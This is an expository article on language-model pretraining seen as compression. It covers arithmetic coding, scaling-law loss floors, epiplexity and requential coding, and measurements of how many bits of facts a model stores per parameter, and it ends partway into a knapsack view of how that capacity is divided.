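# Pretraining as compression: what language models store broadly, weakly or not at all

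## Why learning to predict text is a form of compression

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. At each position, the model uses the preceding text to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model's weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities, and a large model has billions of them.

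Training comes in two stages. Pretraining, the first and larger stage, starts with random weights. A training program runs the model on real text, checks what probability it gave to the actual next token, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. This procedure, called gradient descent, is repeated over billions or trillions of tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is everything that follows, mainly fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good answers. Microsoft AI (2026) built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 in this order, with many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning after pretraining.

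Pretraining teaches a language model only to predict the next token. Base models nevertheless learn grammar, a good deal of geography, some arithmetic and a few passages they can recite word for word, but they don't learn many other things in the same text. Explaining this uneven result requires asking how much each regularity improves the model's predictions during training. A regularity is any pattern that helps a reader predict the next token, from a spelling rule to a single fact. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a unit for measuring this improvement.

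### Bits, loss and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the logarithm is to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 has ten. The average surprisal over a long text is the loss, or cross-entropy, which gradient descent reduces during training.

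Researchers often use natural logarithms instead, which give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the choice only rescales the numbers. The same derivation shows that a model with no information has a loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 15 bits per token for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Perplexity is the same measurement with the logarithm undone. A loss of three bits is a perplexity of 2³ = 8, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

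### How predictions become a file

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, links prediction to compression by turning any sequence of predictions into a file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the message AIXI, written in an alphabet of three letters, A, I and X.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's predictions for the first letter. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so A gets the part from 0 to 0.45. The first letter is A, so the encoder keeps that part. It then runs the model again with A as the context. The model gives I a probability of 0.6, so I gets 60% of the remaining interval, the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After two more letters, the interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341. To record a position inside it, the encoder goes back to the full interval from 0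 to 1 and repeatedly halves it, writing 0 when it keeps the lower half and 1 when it keeps the upper half, until the piece it keeps fits inside the letters' interval. This takes seven halvings, so the file is the seven bits 0101010. Ordinary text encoding would take four bytes, or 32 bits.

The width of the final interval determines the length of the file. That width is the product of the four probabilities, about 0.019, and pointing to an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the length is about the sum of the four surprisals, here 5.7 bits. Rounding up and adding one bit for safety gives seven. The rounding happens only once per message, so for a whole book it is negligible. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) states that the expected length is at most the entropy of the source (the average surprisal under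 its true probabilities), plus the model's excess prediction loss, plus two bits.

Decoding runs the same steps in reverse. The number lies between 0 and 0.45, so the decoder writes down A. It then runs the model to get the predictions after A, finds that the number lies in the part for I, writes down I, and repeats the process for the rest of the message. It recovers the message perfectly, but only because it has the model too. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) lists what has to be identical at both ends: the model, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the rule for how much context the model gets, and the coder's settings.

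The loss multiplied by the number of tokens is the size of the compressed file, so training that lowers the loss also lowers that size, even if nobody ever writes the file. Conversely, a compressor such as gzip implies a set of predictions, because a continuation that adds few bits to the compressed file counts as likely. Delétang and colleagues generated text from gzip this way and got near-gibberish, as expected from a compressor that works mainly by finding repeated strings. The connection was in use before large models existed. Schmidhuber and Heil coupled a small neural network to an arithmetic coder in the 1990s, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) recounts.

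### What one pattern is worth

Suppose a model that hasn't learned some pattern gives a token a probability of 1/8, and a model that has learned it gives the token 1/2. The surprisal drops from three bits to one, which saves two bits each time the token appears.

Probabilities add up to one, so raising this token's probability to 1/2 lowers the combined probability of all the others from 7/8 to 1/2. Whenever one of the others comes instead, encoding it takes 0.8 bits more than before. If the token really does follow half the time, the pattern still saves an average of 0.6 bits per use. But if the model is overconfident in the pattern, using it can easily add more bits than it saves.

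How often a pattern occurs matters even more. A habit of English punctuation that saves two bits once in every thousand tokens saves two billion bits over a trillion tokens of training text. A fact about a village that appears fifty times in the same text, saving two bits each time, saves a hundred. Gradient descent works on the average loss, and learning the punctuation habit lowers that average twenty million times as much as learning the village fact. Since the weights have limited room, a complete account also has to count the space each pattern takes up, which is the idea behind two-part codes. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reason from this space requirement that models store syntax first, then common knowledge, then rare knowledge.

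### The part of the loss that remains

How far the loss can fall is partly a matter of scale. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The term with N measures how far a model with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor, even with perfect training. The term with D measures the further shortfall from finite training on a finite sample of text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E.

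*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed most of the data from a figure in the 2022 paper and found that the original constants were off because the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit has E = 1.82 nats per token instead of 1.69, with A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. Hoffmann and colleagues had used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model, the corrected fit gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 nats (2.85 bits) per token. Doubling the number of parameters would reduce one of the two small terms by a fifth. By this fit, E makes up more than nine tenths of Chinchilla's loss, and no amount of scaling would reduce it.

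E is usually interpreted as the entropy of text itself. A novelist who has written "the first guest to arrive was" could continue with any of a hundred names, and the preceding pages do not determine which. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the loss as the sum of an irreducible part, which is the same for every model, and a reducible part, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. A model can reduce its loss on the training text below E by memorising which name came next, but that does not reduce its loss on a novel it hasn't seen.

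The identity is mathematically sound, but the estimate of E is much less certain because it comes from extrapolating a fitted curve to infinity, not from observation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, produced two curves for the same artificial data. Both were within 1% of the best possible fit, but at 300 times the fitted range they differed 75-fold on the computation needed to reach a given loss. The form of the curve is also open to dispute. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the formula above with the Farseer law, under which the floor can be zero, and argues that in any finite collection a long enough context occurs only once and so determines what follows.

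The floor also varies with the kind of text. For the OLMo models, *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) reports 1.20 bits per character on poetry and 0.69 on Wikipedia. It is therefore safest to treat E as a property of a particular body of text and a particular way of learning from it. Some of E may be structure that would take more computation to find than the learner has.

### A text model compresses pictures and speech

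Delétang and colleagues put the equivalence to work in 2023. They took Chinchilla, whose training data was text from websites, books and code, and used it with an arithmetic coder on one gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. For comparison they ran standard compressors and a small model of the same general type with training on Wikipedia alone. The results, as compressed size in percent of the original:

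| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small Wikipedia model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting the weights | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. With either pair of figures, a text model beat the formats designed for compressing images and speech. The small Wikipedia model more than doubled the size of both files, so training on text does not automatically give a model this ability. Delétang and colleagues credit in-context learning, a large model's ability to pick up the statistics of a sequence while processing it. They consider it possible but unlikely that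 the training text contained images or recordings in some encoded form.

To compress images, a text model still needs an interface that maps pixels into the model's tokens and its predictions back into pixels, as *LUMI* (2026), a later system for images, explains. Delétang and colleagues improvised one by dropping the last bit of every byte, so that the values would pass as plain characters, and storing the dropped bits separately.

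The larger caveat, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that whoever decompresses the file also needs the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, for a file of one gigabyte. This overhead matters less as the amount of text grows. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, calculated the break-even point for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. On news articles from 2026, which were very unlikely to be in the weights because they were published after the model's release, the model needed 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 2.47 for the standard compressor zstd. At that rate, the space saved over zstd equals the size of the weights after 2.88 gigabytes of similar text.

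### What the file keeps and what the weights keep

A language model together with the code for whatever it failed to predict is a lossless copy of a text. People often confuse this with the claim that the weights alone are a compressed copy of the training data, which is true only if "compressed" means lossy, in the way that a summary is.

Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, at 15 bits each, fill about 2.6 terabytes. If the corrected formula's loss of 2.85 bits per token holds for that text, an arithmetic coder would compress it to roughly 500 gigabytes. A decoder with both that compressed file and the 140 gigabytes of model weights could restore the text exactly, including the misspellings. Without the file, the weights still contain the patterns that made the text predictable, but they don't record which token came next wherever the model spread its probability over several.

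According to Pan and colleagues, the deleted part contained the noise and any factual knowledge that exceeded the model's capacity. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes training as lossy compression, in which a model retains only the information that serves its objective.

The weights do hold some text verbatim. When a model predicts a passage with near certainty, the code for that passage shrinks to almost nothing and the model can recite it. However, we can't tell from the code length alone whether the model has memorised the passage, as with a famous speech, or learned a rule that produces it, as with the numbers from one to a thousand.

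### Stored broadly, weakly or not at all

Surprisal also depends on context. Suppose a model is trained on text saying that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. It might give "Boardwalk" a probability of 1/2 at the right place in a Wikipedia article, which is a surprisal of one bit, but give "Oasis" a probability of 1/1,000 after a question about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, which is about ten bits. Asking whether the model has the fact only makes sense if one specifies the conditions under which the model must produce it.

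*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact as its running example and offers a way to pose the question properly. The test starts under the most favourable conditions. The model either completes the original passage, cut off just before the answer, or answers a direct question placed after the passage. It answers eight times without writing out any reasoning first, because reasoning might derive an answer that the weights do not hold. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are correct. The model then has to answer four differently worded questions without the passage, two asking for the club and two asking for the band, and pass the same threshold on all four.

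A fact is broadly stored if the model answers the bare questions directly. It can name the club when asked about the band, and vice versa, and it can use the connection in a setting unlike the one where it learned the fact, such as planning a walk past the landmarks of British pop.

Weak storage covers everything between broad storage and no storage. The model may complete the Wikipedia sentence that states a fact but fail to answer a direct question about it. It may name the club when given the band, but never the reverse. Or it may give the answer only after a paragraph of reasoning, in one sample out of fifty, or after a little further training. Calderon and colleagues separate cases where reasoning helps the model recall the fact from cases where it doesn't. In both, the information is in the weights, but ordinary questioning fails to bring it out.

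If a model has not stored a fact, no cue helps, and the model does no better than guessing. Some guesses will still be right, because a model that has stored the names of a few Manchester clubs will occasionally name the Boardwalk. A fair test therefore compares the true answer with an equally plausible false one. Teaching the model a fact it has not stored should also take about as much training as teaching it an invented fact of the same kind.

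This last verdict is always provisional, because repeated failures prove only that those particular cues did not work. One reliable success is enough to prove that a fact is in the weights. Calderon and colleagues found a small group of facts for which the models failed both encoding tasks but still answered correctly after reasoning. The models may have inferred those answers from other facts, or the tasks may have missed facts that were stored.

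## Which patterns a learner with limited computation can extract

Some patterns leave nothing in the weights because finding them would take more computation than any training run has. For example, a short program can turn encrypted text back into ordinary prose if it has the key, so the text does contain a pattern. But a language model without the key could read a million encrypted pages and still predict the next one no better than chance. Measuring how much a model can learn from a text therefore requires separating structure from noise for a learner with a fixed amount of computation. An older method from information theory also separates the two, but it assumes unlimited computation.

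### The two-part code

A two-part code describes data by giving a model first and then whatever the model fails to predict. Its length is the total number of bits in both parts. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best model is the one that gives the shortest code.

Suppose a file holds a million bits, where every second bit repeats the one before it and the rest come from coin flips. A program that uses the repetition might take 100 bits. Storing the 500,000 coin flips separately brings the total to 500,100 bits, compared with a million without a model. Moving the first thousand coin flips into the program would make it a thousand bits longer and save only a thousand bits of separate storage, so the 100-bit program describes the file's structure and the coin flips are noise.

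The Kolmogorov structure function describes this trade-off for every model size. Pan and colleagues apply it to language models in the form

h(α) = min { −log₂ P(X) : K(P) ≤ α }

X is the data, P is a model that gives it a probability, and K(P) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes P. So h(α) is the smallest residue that any model of at most α bits can leave. In the example, h stays near a million until α reaches 100, drops to 500,000, and then falls by one bit for every bit added to the model. For real text, the curve would fall in many small steps, since different regularities become worth including at different model sizes. Once the curve falls by only one bit for each bit added, the model has captured all the structure, and a larger model only memorises noise. Pan and colleagues interpret the curve as a lower limit on the loss of any language model of a given size,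 whatever its design.

Nobody can compute this function, because no general method finds the shortest program for a given output. A more serious problem here is that K(P) measures a program's length but not its running time.

### Noise from a short program

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random key, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. One such generator might stretch a 256-bit seed to a gigabyte, or eight billion bits. By Shannon's measure, the gigabyte contains 256 bits of information, because the seed determines all of it. Its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, is at most about 256 bits plus the length of the generator. Both figures are correct for an observer who can try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds. A neural network can't try them all, so the gigabyte looks to it like eight billion random bits.

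Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, dealt with this by putting a time limit on the model. For data X and a limit of T steps, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among all programs that can both generate samples and calculate probabilities within T steps. |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over the data that the source might have produced. The two parts of this shortest code are then

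S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with this much computation can extract. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the information that stays unpredictable to that learner. X usually stands for a whole dataset, so both quantities depend on its size.

Epiplexity is low for both very regular and fully random data. A tiny program can predict every bit of a string that repeats 01. No program can predict truly random bits better than chance, so the best one gives all strings the same probability, and it is also tiny. The randomly generated access keys in configuration files are an example of random data. Every new key has a high surprisal, but a model trained on a million of them learns only how long keys are and which characters they use.

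Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output behaves in the same way. If the seed has k bits and the output n bits, then for any time limit that grows as a polynomial in n,

H > n − 2 − n·ε(k) and S ≤ c + n·ε(k)

Here c is a constant, and ε(k) is the small advantage that a fast test can gain in telling the output from true randomness. The proof turns a successful predictor into such a test. Because probabilities add up to one, a model can save t bits or more on at most one string in 2^t. If it saved t bits on the generator's outputs noticeably more often than that, a test could use the size of the saving to tell those outputs from random strings, and the generator wouldn't be secure. So H stays close to n. A learner can always assign every string equal probability, which keeps the sum of S and H within a constant of n, so S is close to zero.

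The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Finzi and colleagues also count hashes, the short, random-looking strings that programs compute from files, as noise of this kind. That is reasonable as long as the text doesn't include the file, since a hash can be computed quickly from its file.

### Sending a model by repeating its training

Measuring epiplexity requires the length of the best program, and the size of a weights file is a poor estimate of that length. A network with billions of parameters takes up the same disk space whether it was trained on ten sentences or a library. A description of how the training went is often much shorter than the file.

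*tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed one billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 megabytes with a language model of 163 million parameters. This was the second-best result on the *Large Text Compression Benchmark* when He submitted it in September 2026. The benchmark adds the size of the decompressor to that of the compressed file, so the total includes everything the receiver needs. At two bytes each, the model's weights alone would take 326 megabytes. Chinchilla compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to a slightly smaller file, but that figure excludes its weights.

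The 105 megabytes include a small starting model of 4.33 megabytes, which He trained in advance. The compressor copies the model's two layers into twelve, uses the result to predict and encode the first stretch of Wikipedia, and then trains it on that stretch. It repeats this with the updated model for each later stretch until the end of the text. The decompressor begins with the same starting model, decodes the first stretch and performs the identical training step, which gives it the model it needs to decode the next one. At the end, both sides have the same fully trained network, although the compressed file never contained that network's weights.

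This method is called prequential coding, from "predictive" and "sequential". The code length is the sum of each piece of text's surprisal, measured just before the model trains on it. On a graph of loss against training tokens, this sum is the area under the curve.

That area is the combined length of the data and the model. Finzi and colleagues separate the two by subtracting the length that the same data would have under the finished model, which leaves the area between the curve and its final value. This area is zero for random data, where the curve is flat, and small for trivial data, where the curve drops at once. It is large when the curve declines slowly over a long time, because the model keeps learning throughout.

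The subtraction is a heuristic. Each of the two lengths is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. There is also no guarantee that a program of the resulting length would run within the time limit.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the heuristic with an actual code for the model. The code uses two networks, a teacher that trains on real data and a student. The student generates numbered samples of text, the teacher selects one, and the student trains on it. The receiver can generate the same samples from a shared random seed, so the file only has to record the number of the selected sample. When the student's predictions already match the teacher's, recording that number takes hardly any bits, so the noise in the data adds almost nothing to the file.

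Prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones, although the two correlated well across datasets in the comparison by Finzi and colleagues. Even the requential estimate probably overstates what the final weights hold because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, the code still includes whatever the student learned early in training and later lost.

Both methods also cover only the networks that gradient descent reaches, whereas the definition includes every program that runs within the time limit. Gradient descent misses some functions that a short, fast program could compute.

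### Learning more than the source contains

Finzi and colleagues ran many of their experiments on elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at the same time. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules, and one byte can specify any of them.

In the first experiment, transformers (the type of network behind language models) were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps of a simple rule. Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, and the models learned this almost immediately. Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour are both 0, and takes the opposite value otherwise. This rule is hardly more complicated, but the models never learned to predict any of the result. Under Rule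 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the models extracted a large amount of structure. This rule produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model can learn how they behave without following every cell. Programs of equal length and running time can thus produce data with very different epiplexity.

A second experiment used only four steps of Rule 30, few enough for a network to compute. The program took a random row of 32 cells, applied the rule four times and deleted the first h cells of the starting row, with h between 0 and 5. The model received the rest of the starting row and had to predict the final row. Since the h hidden cells can take 2^h equally likely values, the lowest possible loss is h bits for the whole row.

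The models reached that limit, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h, the number of hidden cells. This fits a strategy of running every candidate for the hidden cells through the rule and dropping those that conflict with the part of the outcome already seen. Five hidden cells give 32 candidates. The measured epiplexity also grew with h.

The program that made the data had the complete row and only had to apply a simple rule and delete a few cells. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a detective story, an example they take from a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name before the last chapter has to infer it from the clues. A predictor may therefore have to learn more than was in the process that made its data.

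Working backwards does not always take so much computation. In a third experiment, the data were Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it. The chains had eight symbols, so a table of eight rows could define each one. For every example, the program drew a new random table, generated 512 symbols from it, and gave the model the table with h rows missing, followed by the sequence. The model could read the probabilities from any row that was present, but for a missing row it had to estimate them by counting what had followed that symbol earlier in the sequence.

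The final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that both reads the table and counts. The model learned to read the table first and to count later, although here too the program that generated the data never counted anything. Epiplexity was higher when some rows were missing than when the table was complete or entirely absent, because only the mixed cases required both skills.

The evidence for these strategies is indirect, since it comes from loss values and training costs, not from inspecting the networks. Finzi and colleagues suspect that there is no general limit on how much larger the best predictor can be than the program that generated the data. They prove a far weaker result about high epiplexity. If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, then for some sources epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the length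 of the data. The growth measured on natural data is much faster.

More computation can also reduce the amount of structure a learner extracts. For 64 steps of Rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out every fourth row. With less computation, the direct models gave the shorter code, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more about the moving patterns. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models gave the shorter code, and epiplexity dropped sharply. The step-by-step models had probably learned to apply the rule itself, which takes a much shorter program than a catalogue of patterns and collisions. In *Financial Epiplexity*, a theoretical paper on market data, Noguer i Alonso (2026) also proves that epiplexity need not rise steadily with computation. For ordinary text, the corresponding short program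 would simulate the world that the writers lived in, but running it would take more computation than any training run could provide.

### The order of the data

The order of two items can matter a great deal to a learner with limited computation, even though it doesn't change their total Shannon information. Finzi and colleagues trained a model on eight steps of Rule 30, a cellular automaton. The model reached the best possible loss when predicting the later row from the earlier one, but not when recovering the earlier row from the later one. They also prove that such a gap between directions exists for any one-way function that maps each input to a different output of the same length.

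Their most informative test of order used chess games from the website Lichess. One version of the data gave the moves and then the final position, and the other reversed that order. A model can predict the position from the moves just by keeping track of the pieces, but to predict the moves from the position it has to work out how the game could have got there. Since the moves determine the position, an observer with unlimited computation would find the same amount of information in both versions.

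The models had up to 160 million parameters and trained on about five billion tokens. Starting with the position gave higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, so the data were harder to predict but the models also learned more from them. With very little computation the difference disappeared, probably because the models then learned only surface statistics that both versions share.

To test whether the additional structure was useful, Finzi and colleagues took a model with 10 million parameters from each version and fine-tuned it on 50,000 examples of a new task. The two models were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles. The model that had seen positions first, which had the worse pretraining loss, was considerably better at judging which side was ahead and by how much, on a scale of nine grades. Epiplexity counts bits of structure regardless of what they are about, so the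 additional bits may not help with a later task.

### Text, chess and pictures

Finzi and colleagues used the same method to compare kinds of data. They took five billion tokens each of OpenWebText (web pages), chess games and CIFAR-5M (small pictures). They split the text into single characters and the pictures into single grey pixels. With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, web text had the highest epiplexity and chess came second. The pictures had the most total information but the least structure, because more than 99% of their information was noise, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

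Qiu and colleagues later found the same order for text and images and confirmed that random strings and simple repetitions both contain very little structure. Finzi and colleagues suggest the result is one reason pretraining on text gives broader abilities than pretraining on images.

However, the comparison depends on the format of the pictures. If a separate network first replaces patches of pixels with codes from a fixed list, much of the pixel noise disappears before training starts, and the estimated epiplexity rises considerably. The figures for one format therefore don't show how much a model could learn from images in general.

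### How much structure a trillion tokens hold

For datasets too large to train on themselves, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws as ready-made loss curves. In the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, the term with N vanishes for a very large model, so the loss after u tokens of training is E + B/u^b. Training on D tokens ends at a loss of E + B/D^b. The area between the curve and this final value is

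∫₀^D (B/u^b − B/D^b) du = B·D^(1−b)/(1−b) − B·D^(1−b) = b/(1−b) · B · D^(1−b)

With unlimited computation, the shortest code comes from training on as many tokens as the dataset contains. Each additional training token lowers the final loss slightly. This saves that amount on every token in the dataset, but adds the same amount to the area for every token the model has already trained on. The saving exceeds the addition as long as the model has trained on fewer tokens than the dataset contains.

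For a trillion tokens, the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366, give 0.577 × 2,085 × 4.06 × 10⁷, or 4.9 × 10¹⁰ nats of structure, which is about 9 gigabytes. The residue is the final loss multiplied by a trillion. It comes to 343 gigabytes, of which 328 come from the constant E and 15 from the extra loss due to finite training. Structure is therefore about 2.5% of the whole description. The original constants, which Finzi and colleagues used, give about 11 gigabytes of structure and 333 of residue.

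| Data, one trillion tokens | Structure | Residue |
|---|---|---|
| Text, corrected constants | 9 GB | 343 GB |
| Text, original constants | 11 GB | 333 GB |
| Pictures of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.6 GB | 416 GB |

The last row applies the same expression to the constants Finzi and colleagues list for pictures. Replacing patches with codes raises the amount of structure to about 1.7 gigabytes, still far below the figure for text.

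These numbers are rough because they rely on the prequential heuristic, which tends to overestimate, and assume a model of unlimited size. The scaling law also doesn't hold at the very start of training, but this has little effect because the first billion tokens contribute only about 3% of the area for text. How the estimate grows with more text is probably more reliable than its exact size. Doubling the text roughly doubles the residue but increases the structure by only 55%, because the old text already contains much of what the new text could teach.

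### Epiplexity as a guide to useful data

If epiplexity measures what a model can learn from a dataset, it should help in choosing training data. Finzi and colleagues offer some early evidence from an existing selection method, designed without epiplexity in mind, that favours sources on which the loss is falling fastest. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 125 billion tokens chosen this way did better on seven tests than one trained with ordinary sampling, and the selected data also had higher epiplexity.

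*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) presents a selection method that fits a scaling law to the loss on each source, predicts how much epiplexity more tokens from that source would add, and fills each batch accordingly. Both this method and a companion method for generating data outperformed the best earlier methods. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither prequential nor requential coding naturally gives a signal for each batch that takes little compute and that gradient descent could optimise directly. Predicting the gain from fitted curves avoids this difficulty.

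*PRECOCIAL* (2026) runs a more demanding test on 26 programs that generate artificial training data. For each program, it compares the epiplexity of the data with how well a model predicts Wikipedia text after pretraining on that data and fine-tuning for 10,000 steps. Data with higher epiplexity tended to lead to lower perplexity, meaning better predictions. The rank correlation was −0.64, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. Time-bounded entropy had almost no correlation with perplexity (−0.08).

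The measure was much less useful for choosing between similar programs. *PRECOCIAL* finds its programs by automatic search, improving them over several rounds. In two of three searches, the fifth-round program had higher epiplexity than the final program, although the final program led to better predictions.

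## How much fits in the weights and what wins the room

Under the corrected scaling law, a trillion tokens of text contain about 9 gigabytes, or 70 billion bits, of structure that a model of unlimited size could learn. A real model has a fixed number of weights, usually 16-bit numbers, and training can fill only part of each one with information. Two notable measurements of that part are about 3.6 and about 2 bits per parameter. At those rates, 70 billion bits would fill between 20 and 35 billion parameters that held nothing else, so a smaller model has to leave some of the structure out.

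### Filling a model with random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity, the number of bits of information about its training data that a model can hold. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each string 704. The strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can lower a string's surprisal only by memorising it. The amount memorised per string is 704 bits minus the string's code length under the trained model.

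Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorised small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total number of memorised bits stopped rising, and the researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings. Capacity was roughly proportional to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

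Numerical precision made little difference to capacity. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the size of the weights but raised the average from 3.51 to only 3.83 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss weight values that would store more.

### Two bits per parameter for facts

A year earlier, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had measured capacity with invented biographies. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the sentences stating these facts varied in wording and order. The facts about one person, excluding the name, came to 47.6 bits. The model also has to store which of 160 million possible names appear in the set, which brings the total to about 55 bits per person for a set of a million people.

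Allen-Zhu and Li measured what a model had learned by adding up its surprisal on the names and facts, excluding the surrounding phrases, and comparing the total with the bits that someone who knew nothing about these people would need. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters reached a peak of at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Storing the names and facts for a million people therefore takes about 27 million parameters.

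The rate hardly depended on the model's width or depth. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, stored only 1.3 times less per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

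The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter has at least two likely causes. One is that a model trained on the biographies has to use some of its weights to encode sentence patterns and connect each fact to many wordings, none of which counts towards the 2 bits, while every memorised bit of a random string counts towards the 3.6. The other is training length. Morris and colleagues ran a million steps of 2,048 strings each, so each string in a set of 36,000 appeared about 57,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped at 1,000 exposures, and with only 100 they measured 1 bit per parameter.

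The measured capacity depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter in transformers that memorised random labels, but did not pick out the point in training when storage was highest. Two bits per parameter is a reasonable working value for facts that a model can use in new wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li tested for this ability by fine-tuning models on questions about half the people and then asking about the other half.

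### A challenge to the linear rule

In all three measurements, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that this understates what transformers can do. Their facts were random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France). For each of 11 sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact. They tuned the training settings automatically and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. The necessary width, the number of values that represent each token inside the network, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the earlier linear results to short training and too little tuning.

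Their parameter count, however, leaves out the embedding table, which has one row for every entity and relation and grew with the number of facts in their experiments. Random facts can't be compressed, so storing N of them takes at least N bits. The parameters outside the table grow only as the square of log N, so there are soon far too few of them to hold that much. The table must therefore be storing most of the information. A language model's vocabulary is fixed before training, and learning a new fact about Paris doesn't add a row to its table, so the limit of a few bits per parameter still stands. The complaint about short training is fair, because Allen-Zhu and Li's own figure doubled between 100 and 1,000 exposures.

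### Competition for room as a knapsack problem

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) treats the division of capacity as a knapsack problem. If a bag can carry only a certain weight and the goods can be cut to any size, it is best to pack the goods with the highest value per kilogram first. In a language model, the bag is the capacity in bits, and an item's value is how much it lowers the average loss. The model stores a pattern only if that pattern lowers the average loss more per bit than the alternatives.

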